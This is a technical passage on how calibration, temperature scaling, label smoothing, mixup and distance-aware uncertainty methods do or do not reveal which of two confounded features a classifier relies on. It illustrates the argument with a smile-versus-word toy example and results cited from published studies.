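The first premise is only approximately true of real networks, which may detect one feature less reliably than the other, as with the stacked digits and vehicles. But a difference in accuracy or log loss shows only how well a network detects each feature, not which one the developer meant. A developer who trains many networks and keeps the one with the best validation score will tend to keep one that relies on the easier feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this outcome for training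 sets with strong but incomplete confounding. For some of these sets, the selected networks were right on nearly all test images where the shortcut worked and wrong on nearly all the others.

The premise also fails if the developer changes the validation set. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes validation sets in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes. One large network showed weaker signs of relying on the shortcut when early stopping used such a set instead of one that kept the training correlation. This is a good precaution, but someone must already have identified the shortcut, and the validation data are no longer in-distribution.

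The second premise follows from the formulas, which contain only probabilities and labels. It doesn't cover measurements taken inside the network. The same medical-imaging work found that reliance on a shortcut was associated with overconfidence in intermediate layers. The argument therefore leaves open whether a developer could detect the choice by inspecting the network.

Log loss doesn't reveal the choice either, because it is averaged over inputs that occur. Conflict images have zero weight in that average, so a classifier can give any answer to them and still reach the minimum. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true probabilities minimise log loss, but that result concerns the same average.

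### Calibration on conflict inputs and other shifted data

If the argument is right, calibration on ordinary data should be a poor guide to calibration on conflict inputs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports relevant figures for seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In two of the tests, each with 300 pairs of sentences, the models had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. One test, e-SNLI, uses ordinary pairs. The other, HANS, uses pairs with so much overlap in wording that a model relying on overlap will tend to answer "follows" even when that is wrong. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "the artist slept".

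| Model | Parameters | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI calibration error | HANS accuracy | HANS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 96.0% | 0.052 | 73.7% | 0.178 |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 86.7% | 0.037 | 67.7% | 0.189 |
| d1 | 3 billion | 91.7% | 0.071 | 94.3% | 0.064 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 92.3% | 0.049 | 92.3% | 0.025 |

Calibration on e-SNLI did not predict which models would be badly calibrated on HANS. Laya and the largest Clef model had almost the same calibration error on e-SNLI, but on HANS Laya's was seven times larger. Laya also had the highest e-SNLI accuracy of all seven models, so a developer choosing by that test would have picked it. On pairs like the one about the artist, the two smallest models were right only 16% to 21% of the time. The three models not in the table, all with at least 4 billion parameters, had calibration errors below 0.09 on HANS.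 The models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size, and the comparison did not test complete confounding.

Researchers have studied milder changes in the data for longer. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared many methods for estimating uncertainty on data that had shifted away from the training distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reproduced some of these experiments in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* and found that calibration error rose as the test images became more corrupted.

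Newer networks don't always follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094. Corrupting the photographs lowered the recent networks' accuracy more than their confidence, which partly offset the underconfidence. Their calibration therefore improved even though they made more mistakes.

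Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new X-ray scanners and different stains on tissue slides. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both in-distribution and shifted data. But other changes that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on in-distribution data, so a developer who selected for the best in-distribution calibration could reject the option that was better calibrated under shift. These shifts change many properties of an image at once, so the results are less direct evidence about conflict inputs than the HANS figures.

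### When 1% of images are conflicts

If the word and the smile agree on every validation image, calibration cannot reveal which one a classifier uses. It can also fail to reveal this when the validation set contains conflicts. Suppose the smile always determines the correct label, 1% of images have the wrong word, and a classifier reads only the word and always reports 99% confidence. The classifier is right on 99% of images, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on every image where the word and the smile conflict.

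| Face | Word | Images | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | 4,950 | "happy" | 99% | 100% |
| Not smiling | SAD | 4,950 | "sad" | 99% | 100% |
| Smiling | SAD | 50 | "sad" | 99% | 0% |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | 50 | "happy" | 99% | 0% |

The classifier is right on 9,900 of the 10,000 images. Its accuracy at 99% confidence is exactly 99%, so its calibration error is zero, even though it is wrong on every conflict image. For a classifier that can use only the word, 99% is the confidence that minimises the loss.

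A classifier that reads only the smile and also reports 99% confidence would be right every time. Its calibration error would be 0.01, so it would score worse than the word classifier on calibration. It would score better on accuracy (100% against 99%) and log loss (0.010 against 0.056). The first premise has failed here, and a developer who had both classifiers could tell them apart. A developer with only the word classifier would see high accuracy and perfect calibration, with no indication that all the errors were of one kind.

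This can happen because calibration is an average over all inputs that receive the same confidence. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't be used to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example in which a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, and 60% of them have it. But the group could consist of two halves, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

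Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that makes the hidden part explicit:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Irreducible loss comes from randomness in the labels. Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to inputs whose true probabilities differ. With squared error, it is the variance of those true probabilities. In the table above, the classifier's answer has a true probability of 1 for 99% of images and 0 for the rest, so the grouping loss is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The other two terms are zero, so a calibration test detects none of the loss.

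Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing inputs with similar confidence into regions and comparing accuracy across those regions. They find grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially on shifted data. With complete confounding, however, every validation answer is correct, so the regions would show no difference in accuracy.

Conformal coverage has the same weakness as calibration because it is guaranteed only on average over all inputs. In the 1% example, prediction sets containing only the word's label would meet a 99% coverage target while missing the correct label on every conflict image. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage for each input is impossible in general.

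### Calibration within subgroups

A developer could look for hidden errors by checking whether the model is calibrated in each of many overlapping subgroups, a requirement called multicalibration. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes a measure equal to the largest calibration error among a fixed list of groups. For the word classifier above, this value would be 0.99 if the list included smiling faces marked SAD.

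Checking calibration for each feature separately would not reveal the problem. Of the 5,000 smiling faces, 4,950 have the word HAPPY, so the classifier is right on 99% of them. It is also right on 99% of unsmiling faces, 99% of images marked HAPPY and 99% of images marked SAD. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on all four groups, and the problem appears only when images are grouped by both face and word.

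Subgroup tests are still useful. In most comparisons in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which used a fundraising dataset and US census data, the subgroup measure found significantly more miscalibration than the whole-population measure. But the list of subgroups can be short. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, such as race, gender and insurance type, which gave about 14 to 28 combinations. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need developers to specify the protected groups, and Meta uses it in hundreds of production models. Under complete confounding, however, no method can measure calibration on the conflict group, because the validation set contains no images from that group.

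Calibration within subgroups can even encourage a shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays where 75% of patients with the condition had a chest drain. Ordinary training tends to calibrate predictions separately for patients with and without drains, matching each group's rate of disease. A calibrated network should give higher probabilities to patients with drains, because they are more likely to have a collapsed lung in the training data. One network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together. On images where they conflicted, its AUC was 0.23, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them.

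Kina and Petersen then recalibrated each group as if the disease were equally common in both. If the disease rate in a group is π and the common rate is 50%, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (1 − π)/π

For a group with a 75% disease rate, the formula divides the odds by three, so a probability of 75% becomes 50%. After recalibration, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of images. The method works only if we know which patients have drains and the correlation has exceptions. If every patient with a drain had a collapsed lung, the disease rate π would be 1 and a calibrated network would give infinite odds, so the formula would multiply infinity by zero.

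### Calibration in several environments

The main exception is when the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the developer requires calibration in each one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that gives patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between hospitals.

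Suppose two equally large sets of face images have these rates of agreement with the correct label:

| Environment | Word agrees with label | Smile agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 75% |
| Both together | 85% | 75% |

A word classifier with 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the combined data and more accurate than a smile classifier. But it is five points underconfident in environment A and five points overconfident in environment B, and no single confidence value can fix both errors. A smile classifier with 75% confidence is calibrated in each environment.

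Wald and colleagues prove a more general result for linear classifiers, assuming unlimited data and features with bell-shaped distributions. If there are more than twice as many environments as unstable features, and the environments differ enough, a classifier calibrated in all of them must give the unstable features zero weight. The classifier must also be required to be accurate, because one that always predicts the average rate of illness is calibrated in every environment with that rate.

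They tested the idea on satellite images, measuring accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the test set. Ordinary training gave 32.6%, and recalibrating on the pooled validation data gave 33.1%. Recalibrating to limit the worst error in any one training environment raised accuracy to 37.2%, and penalising calibration errors in each environment during further training raised it to 44.2%. On tissue slides from a new hospital, both recalibration methods raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%, so recalibrating by environment was not consistently better than pooling. The training penalty again did best, at 75.8%.

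Requiring calibration in each environment works only if the correlation between a feature and the label varies between environments. If the word agreed with the label 85% of the time in both A and B, the word classifier would be calibrated in both. It would also be calibrated in both if the word and the smile always agreed, even if the environments used different cameras, lighting and people. If the smile is always right, but the word is always right in A and sometimes wrong in B, then B must contain conflict images, so the combined data are no longer fully confounded. The method also selects whichever feature has a stable relationship with the label. If the word's agreement with the label stayed fixed and the smile's varied, it would select the word, even if the developer wanted an emotion detector.

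## Temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup

Temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup are standard ways to correct a network that is overconfident on validation images. Temperature scaling rescales the logits after training. Label smoothing and mixup change the labels during training, and mixup also changes the images. Lower confidence on conflict inputs can't serve as a warning if confidence on ordinary images falls with it. The table shows each method's effect on the linear classifier in the two-feature example, trained from zero weights.

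| Method | Confidence on an ordinary image | Confidence that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| None, after long training | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| Temperature scaling, no validation errors | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| Temperature scaling, 1% of validation labels wrong | 99% | 97.5% |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 95% | 91% |
| Mixup, all mixing proportions equally likely | 97% | 94% |

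None of the methods changes the three-to-one ratio of the weights here, so the conflict logit is always 0.8 times the ordinary one.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

probability of "happy" = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation images, without changing the network. The predicted labels stay the same because the division doesn't change which logit is largest.

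Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five other corrections and found it surprisingly effective. It cut the calibration error of their 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5% to 1.9%. But they assume that the validation and test images come from the same distribution, and conflict images come from a different one.

Temperature scaling, which developers use to reduce overconfidence, makes the classifier more confident in the two-feature example. The classifier labels every validation image correctly, so the loss log(1 + e^(−L/T)) keeps falling as T shrinks, and the best temperature is as close to zero as the software allows. Even at T = 0.5, a training logit of 6 becomes 12, and confidence on the conflict image rises from 99.2% to 99.99%.

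If annotators instead mislabelled 1% of the validation images at random, the loss is lowest at 99% confidence, or a logit of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. A classifier with a training logit of 9.21 therefore gets a temperature of 2, which lowers its conflict logit from 7.37 to 3.68, or 97.5% confidence. The size of this correction depends on how often the annotators made mistakes, not on whether the word and the smile conflict.

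Some other corrections would remove even the small difference in confidence between ordinary images and conflict images. Histogram binning sorts validation predictions into bins by probability and gives every prediction in a bin the same corrected value. With ten bins of equal width, 99.99% and 99.94% fall into the same bin, so an ordinary image and a conflict image get the same confidence.

Users might still benefit if the classifier could abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below some threshold. With two labels, temperature scaling cannot improve the choice of which images to reject, because it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. Any threshold on the scaled confidences therefore rejects the same images as some threshold on the original ones.

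With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0 and 0 and another has 2, 0.7 and −5. At a temperature of 1, the first has slightly higher confidence, 78.7% against 78.5%, but at a temperature of 2 it has lower confidence, 57.6% against 64.4%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports that such reversals are rare in practice. The paper measures how far classifiers that can abstain fall short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. In its experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Only corrections that also used richer information about each input improved the ranking meaningfully.

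The word classifier that reports 99% confidence on every image is an extreme case. At any temperature, it could only reject images at random, so abstaining would not improve its accuracy. A correction that used the image itself could do better, but only if the developer had some conflict images to fit it on.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the correct label a target probability of 1 and every other label 0. Label smoothing moves a share α of that probability to all K labels equally:

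target for the correct label = 1 − α + α/K
target for each other label = α/K

Developers use it mainly because it often improves accuracy on new images. With two labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%, and the loss is

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Training data with 5% of the labels wrong at random gives the same loss, so the result is also the same: a logit of 2.94, with 95% confidence on ordinary images and 91% on the conflict image.

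The smoothed targets fix the value of 3a + b at 2.94 but not the split between the two weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches 0.88 on the word and 0.29 on the smile. If it starts from the balanced weights 1 and 3, where the logit is 6, it has to reduce the logit, and each step lowers the word's weight three times as much as the smile's. It ends at 0.08 and 2.69. With the balanced weights, the classifier would have been uncertain about the smiling face marked SAD, but after label smoothing it follows the smile and labels the face "happy" with 92% confidence.

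On real images, label smoothing can also make confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in the strength of smoothing. When they set the confidence threshold so that at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers were wrong, the smoothed networks accepted almost no images.

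| Smoothing (α) | Wrong answers on accepted photographs | Wrong answers on accepted sketches | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 27.4% |

Xia and colleagues explain this from the gradients. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

α × (1 − probability of error) − α/K

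The push toward lower confidence is strongest where the network is probably right, so correct answers lose more confidence than wrong ones. Sketches are not conflict inputs, and a fully confounded training set has no errors to make the push uneven. But the result shows that a network with lower confidence overall can be relatively more confident about unfamiliar images.

Xia and colleagues largely reversed the damage by dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size. This can't detect a conflict in the two-feature example, because with two labels and logits centred on zero, as in their procedure, it gives every image the same score.

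### Mixup

Mixup trains the network on blends of two training images, with their labels blended in the same proportion:

new image = λ × (first image) + (1 − λ) × (second image)
new label = λ × (first label) + (1 − λ) × (second label)

The proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a setting α determines its distribution. Small values of α keep λ mostly near 0 or 1, α = 1 makes all proportions equally likely, and large values keep λ near one half. A blend of 70% smiling HAPPY face and 30% unsmiling SAD face looks like a double exposure, and its label is 70% "happy".

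The two training combinations in the two-feature example are the points (3, 1) and (−3, −1), with the word feature first. A blend of the two is

λ × (3, 1) + (1 − λ) × (−3, −1) = (2λ − 1) × (3, 1)

At λ = 0.7 this is (1.2, 0.4). Every blend lies on the line between the two points, where the word feature is three times the smile feature. The conflict images, (−3, 1) and (3, −1), are not on that line, so they never appear in training however many blends the developer makes, and the larger training set is still confounded.

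Mixup limits the logit because a classifier with very large weights would be too confident about the blended images. If all mixing proportions are equally likely, the loss is lowest at a training logit of about 3.5, which gives 97% confidence on ordinary images and 94% on the conflict image.

The related method CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. In principle, it could paste a SAD caption onto a smiling face and train the network on this conflict image with a mixed label. Ordinary mixup blends whole images, so it fades the caption and the mouth by the same amount.

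The evidence that mixup improves calibration comes largely from *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019). The table gives the calibration errors of ResNet-18, one of the paper's networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α of 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α of 1 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.066 |

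Mild mixup helped a little, while stronger mixup made the network underconfident and its calibration worse. Blending the images without blending the labels did not give the same benefit, so the softer labels seem to matter. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration. Valdenegro-Toro still presents it as improving both calibration and accuracy while making training longer. The choice of α may partly explain the disagreement.

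Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then showed it random noise and objects from other classes. The AUC measures how well confidence ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Compared with ordinary training, mixup raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 for unseen objects and from 0.73 to 0.96 for noise.

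These gains may not carry over to conflict inputs, which are made of familiar features, whereas random noise contains none.

Temperature scaling lowered the AUC for detecting unseen objects to 0.56 and for detecting noise to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Thulasidasan and colleagues say it reduced confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The result comes from a single network, and such a large drop in AUC is hard to reconcile with the finding that rescaling rarely changes how images rank by confidence.

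### A preference for features that vary little

So far the smile and the word have had the same strength in every image. In photographs, some smiles are broad and others faint, while a printed caption can look almost the same each time. Chidambaram and Ge show that when one feature varies more than the other, label smoothing and mixup affect which feature a classifier uses, as well as how confident it is.

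They divide the input into two groups of numbers. The low-variance feature hardly varies among examples with the same label y, while the high-variance feature varies a lot. In their example, one feature is always 0.1y and the other lies anywhere between y and 10y. Each predicts the label perfectly.

With ordinary training, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, which depends on the hardest examples. In those examples, the constant feature is 0.1y and the varying feature is y, where y is the label (±1), so the varying feature gets ten times the weight. With label smoothing of 0.1, the loss is lowest when every example has a logit of 2.94 towards its correct label. The varying feature can't produce the same logit for every example because its size varies up to tenfold between them. A weight of 29.4 on the constant feature and zero on the varying one gives every example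 the required logit.

The theorems make this general for linear classifiers with two labels. For label smoothing of any strength between 0 and 1, and for mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ that actually blends images, every set of weights that minimises the loss satisfies

size of the weights on the high-variance feature < constant × variance of the low-variance feature

As the low-variance feature becomes steadier, the weight on the other feature shrinks towards zero. The theorems assume that the inputs are bounded and average to zero, that the low-variance feature is correlated with the label, and that the high-variance feature varies in every direction after multiplication by the label. They describe the minimum of the loss on unlimited data, which a real training run may not reach.

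Weight decay instead favours the feature that separates the labels better, even if it varies a lot, so the choice of training method can decide which concept a classifier learns.

This makes label smoothing worse for conflict inputs than the first table suggests. Suppose the word feature is always 3y, but the smile feature is 0.5y in half the images and 1.5y in the rest. With smoothing of 0.1, the loss is now lowest when the smile feature has zero weight. The classifier is then 95% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad". It is equally confident on ordinary images, so the drop from 95% to 91% disappears.

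For non-linear networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the label-smoothing and mixup losses exceed their minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the network's outputs. A network with a loss near this minimum must therefore give similar outputs for images with the same label, but the result doesn't determine which feature it uses.

Their experiments with ordinary photographs agree with this weaker result. The table shows ResNet-18 networks, all trained with weight decay.

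| Added method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 output variance | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 0.133 | 31.6% | 0.406 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 0.099 | 28.6% | 0.188 |
| Mixup | 5.9% | 0.059 | 26.8% | 0.143 |

Label smoothing and mixup both lowered the error rate and the variance of the outputs, so the steady features in these photographs were apparently useful. Their effect on the variance inside the network was less consistent. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 198 to 33 with smoothing and 18 with mixup, but in the deeper ResNet-101 it rose from 491 to 2,280 with smoothing and 1,701 with mixup, with large differences between runs.

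Chidambaram and Ge then added a steady feature that was useless outside the training set. In photographs of airplanes and cars, they set one colour value in the top left pixel of each training image to 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. Linear classifiers trained with label smoothing or mixup relied heavily on that value and had high error rates on unaltered test photographs at every strength of smoothing or mixup tested. Classifiers trained with weight decay made significantly fewer errors. A classifier trained with none of these methods also did poorly, so the experiment is stronger evidence that weight decay helped than that smoothing and mixup did harm.

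Another test trained ResNet-18 on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with a fixed random pattern for each class added to its training images as extra colour channels. In the test images, these channels were set to zero. With label smoothing and mixup, test error fell at first and then rose as the networks came to rely on the patterns, while with weight decay it fell and levelled off. Weight decay also failed when the patterns varied slightly from image to image, unless the variation was several orders of magnitude smaller than the pattern. These experiments removed the misleading feature at test time and measured errors. They did not test images in which the two features indicated different classes, or report confidence.

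### When mixup learns more features

In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) study data in which some features are common and others rare. Ordinary training learns only the common features, while mixup also learns the rare ones from blends that contain both. Most of the benefit comes early in training, so they suggest stopping mixup before the end. However, each example in their model has either the common or the rare feature for its label, whereas every example in a confounded training set has both features, and neither is rare.

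The second result is closer to concept ambiguity. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which each label has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way can end up learning only one of the two features for almost every label. With midpoint mixup, which always uses λ = 0.5, the network learns both with high probability. The proof assumes many labels and a large training set. Midpoint mixup also outperformed ordinary training in experiments on image benchmarks with added features.

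This doesn't contradict the later theorems, because the two features in the 2022 data share a fixed total strength. If one has strength 0.9, the other has 0.1. A weight of 10 on the first feature alone would give a logit of 9 for some examples and 1 for others, while a weight of 10 on each feature always gives 10. Using both features keeps the output steady, so a method that favours steady outputs learns both.

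With a classifier of this kind, low confidence would sometimes serve as a warning. If an input combined a feature of one label with a feature of another at equal strength, both labels would get a logit of 5, and the classifier would split its probability evenly between them. If the strengths were 0.7 and 0.3, the logits would be 7 and 3, and the classifier would be about 98% confident in the stronger feature's label.

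Midpoint mixup has no such effect in the two-feature example. The midpoint of the two training points is (0, 0), with a target of 50%. The linear classifier outputs 50% there whatever its weights are, so training on these blends never changes the weights. The remaining pairs have identical features and labels, so blending them reproduces the original training point. The weights keep growing in a three-to-one ratio, as they do without mixup.

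## Distance from the training data and feature collapse

A smiling face marked SAD never occurs in the training data, so a classifier that lost confidence on unfamiliar inputs might give a warning where the standard corrections do not. But ordinary networks often become more confident as an input moves away from the data. Distance-aware methods are meant to make uncertainty rise with an input's distance from the training examples. They work fairly well on pictures of unfamiliar things, but a conflict input is harder to detect because only the combination of its parts is unfamiliar.

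### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network will give a high-confidence prediction for almost any input scaled up far enough. Such a network is a linear function as long as ReLU sets the same units to zero, so it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and applies one linear function in each.

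Suppose someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α. The input moves outwards in a straight line, eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the logit for label k is

logit for k = α × (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The label with the largest v_k · x pulls further ahead as α grows, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two labels have the same v in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

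In the two-feature example, the linear classifier with weights 1.8 and 0.6 is 99.2% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad". Doubling both features raises this to 99.993%. The balanced classifier with weights 1 and 3 is one of the rare exceptions, because its logit for that image is zero at every scale. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the effect, because after dividing the logits by T, an α about T times larger produces the same confidence.

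The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the effect also doesn't occur in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's activity within bounds.

A conflict image is not far away in this sense either, because all four combinations of word and smile lie at the same distance from the origin, √(3² + 1²) = 3.16.

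A method that corrects only overconfidence far from the training data can therefore miss a conflict. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's last-layer features. Squares grow faster than the features, so the extra class has the highest logit far from the data. But if the last layer contained only the word and the smile, the squares would be 9 and 1 for all four combinations, so the extra class would get the same logit on a conflict image as on an ordinary one.

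Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give every label equal probability on noise images. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets, but a smiling face marked SAD doesn't resemble either kind of image.

### A last layer that measures distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from a worst-case argument. Outside the region that the training data cover, the labels could follow any rule at all. The safest prediction is then

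P(input is familiar) × the network's prediction + P(input is unfamiliar) × equal probability for every label

An ordinary last layer can't supply the probability that an input is familiar, because its logits depend on distance from the decision boundary, not from the data. Liu and colleagues replace this layer with a Gaussian process, which treats the logit as an unknown function whose values at nearby points are correlated. The correlation is e^(−d²/2) for two inputs a distance d apart. The logit's variance is therefore small close to a training example and returns to its starting value, here 1, far from all of them.

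This would work in the two-feature example. A smiling face marked SAD is 2 units from an unsmiling face marked SAD and 6 units from a smiling face marked HAPPY, so its correlation is 0.14 with the first and almost zero with the second. If the training images have settled logits of −6 and 6, the variance at the conflict image is 0.98, close to the maximum. The expected logit is −0.8, which gives 69% confidence in "sad", compared with 99.2% for the linear classifier.

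The result depends on how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If it took six times the distance to fall by the same amount, the variance would be only 0.10 and confidence in "sad" would return to 99.2%. Both versions label every training image correctly.

A real network also measures distance between internal representations rather than between features. The four-weight network in which the smile had almost no effect multiplies the word by 1.41 in its first layer and the smile by 0.24. After that layer, the conflict image is only 0.49 units from the unsmiling SAD image, and the variance falls from 0.98 to 0.21. With complete feature collapse, the two images would have the same representation and the variance would be zero.

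### The two-sided distance bound

To prevent collapse, Liu and colleagues want the hidden layers h to satisfy

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, with L₁ above zero. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from having huge effects.

The SNGP method relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. If g(x) differs between any two inputs by at most α times the distance between them, with α below 1, the block's outputs are at least 1 − α times as far apart as its inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by too large a factor.

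*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains why a network with a Gaussian-process output may collapse its features without such a constraint. Part of the training objective rewards simple correlations between the training examples, and the network can increase this reward by moving their representations closer together. The paper's method, DUE, uses the same constraint as SNGP but approximates the Gaussian process differently. SNGP's approximation has a fixed number of random features, so its uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, even where there are no data. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between the data after 1,000 examples and almost certain there after a million, while DUE's uncertainty stayed about the same.

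Both groups trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether uncertainty separated its photographs from SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. They used different scores, each with a maximum of 1, so results can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Liu and colleagues (precision–recall score) | van Amersfoort and colleagues (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.932 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.940 |
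| DUE | Not included | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of 10 or 5 networks | 0.964 | 0.967 |

SNGP's advantage over an ordinary network was large in one comparison and very small in the other. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without spectral normalisation, which scored 0.976, so most of their gain on this test did not require the distance bound. On the task of recognising requests about topics outside a chatbot's services, SNGP raised the AUC from 0.897 to 0.969.

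Van Amersfoort and colleagues report evidence for feature collapse. Without the constraint, an earlier Gaussian-process method had an AUC of 0.498 on house numbers, no better than guessing. With the constraint, the AUC was 0.959. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

### What the bound does not guarantee

The mathematical guarantee fails for nearly all the image networks that rely on it. Smith, Huang and colleagues prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that no function that reduces the number of dimensions can satisfy the two-sided bound. Image networks do reduce the number of dimensions, so an image can always change in some directions with almost no effect on its representation. Many small steps in such directions can produce a very different image with nearly the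 same representation.

The guarantee also requires a stretching limit below 1, but developers usually set it higher because that works better. DUE used 3, and *probly* (2026), a toolkit for uncertainty estimation, uses 6 for SNGP. Even a limit below 1 can give very little protection against collapse. With ten residual blocks and a limit of 0.5, the lower bound L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The network could then shrink the 2-unit difference made by a smile to about 0.002 and still satisfy the bound.

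Smith and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the difference between two images consists mainly of broad patterns of light and dark, residual blocks preserve some of it under certain conditions. This guarantee would protect a change in the fine lines around a mouth less than a change in the background.

Some later methods try to get the lower bound in other ways. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes a version that attaches the raw input to the learned features, so no part of the input can disappear completely. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) enforces only the upper bound and assumes that pretraining has already prevented collapse.

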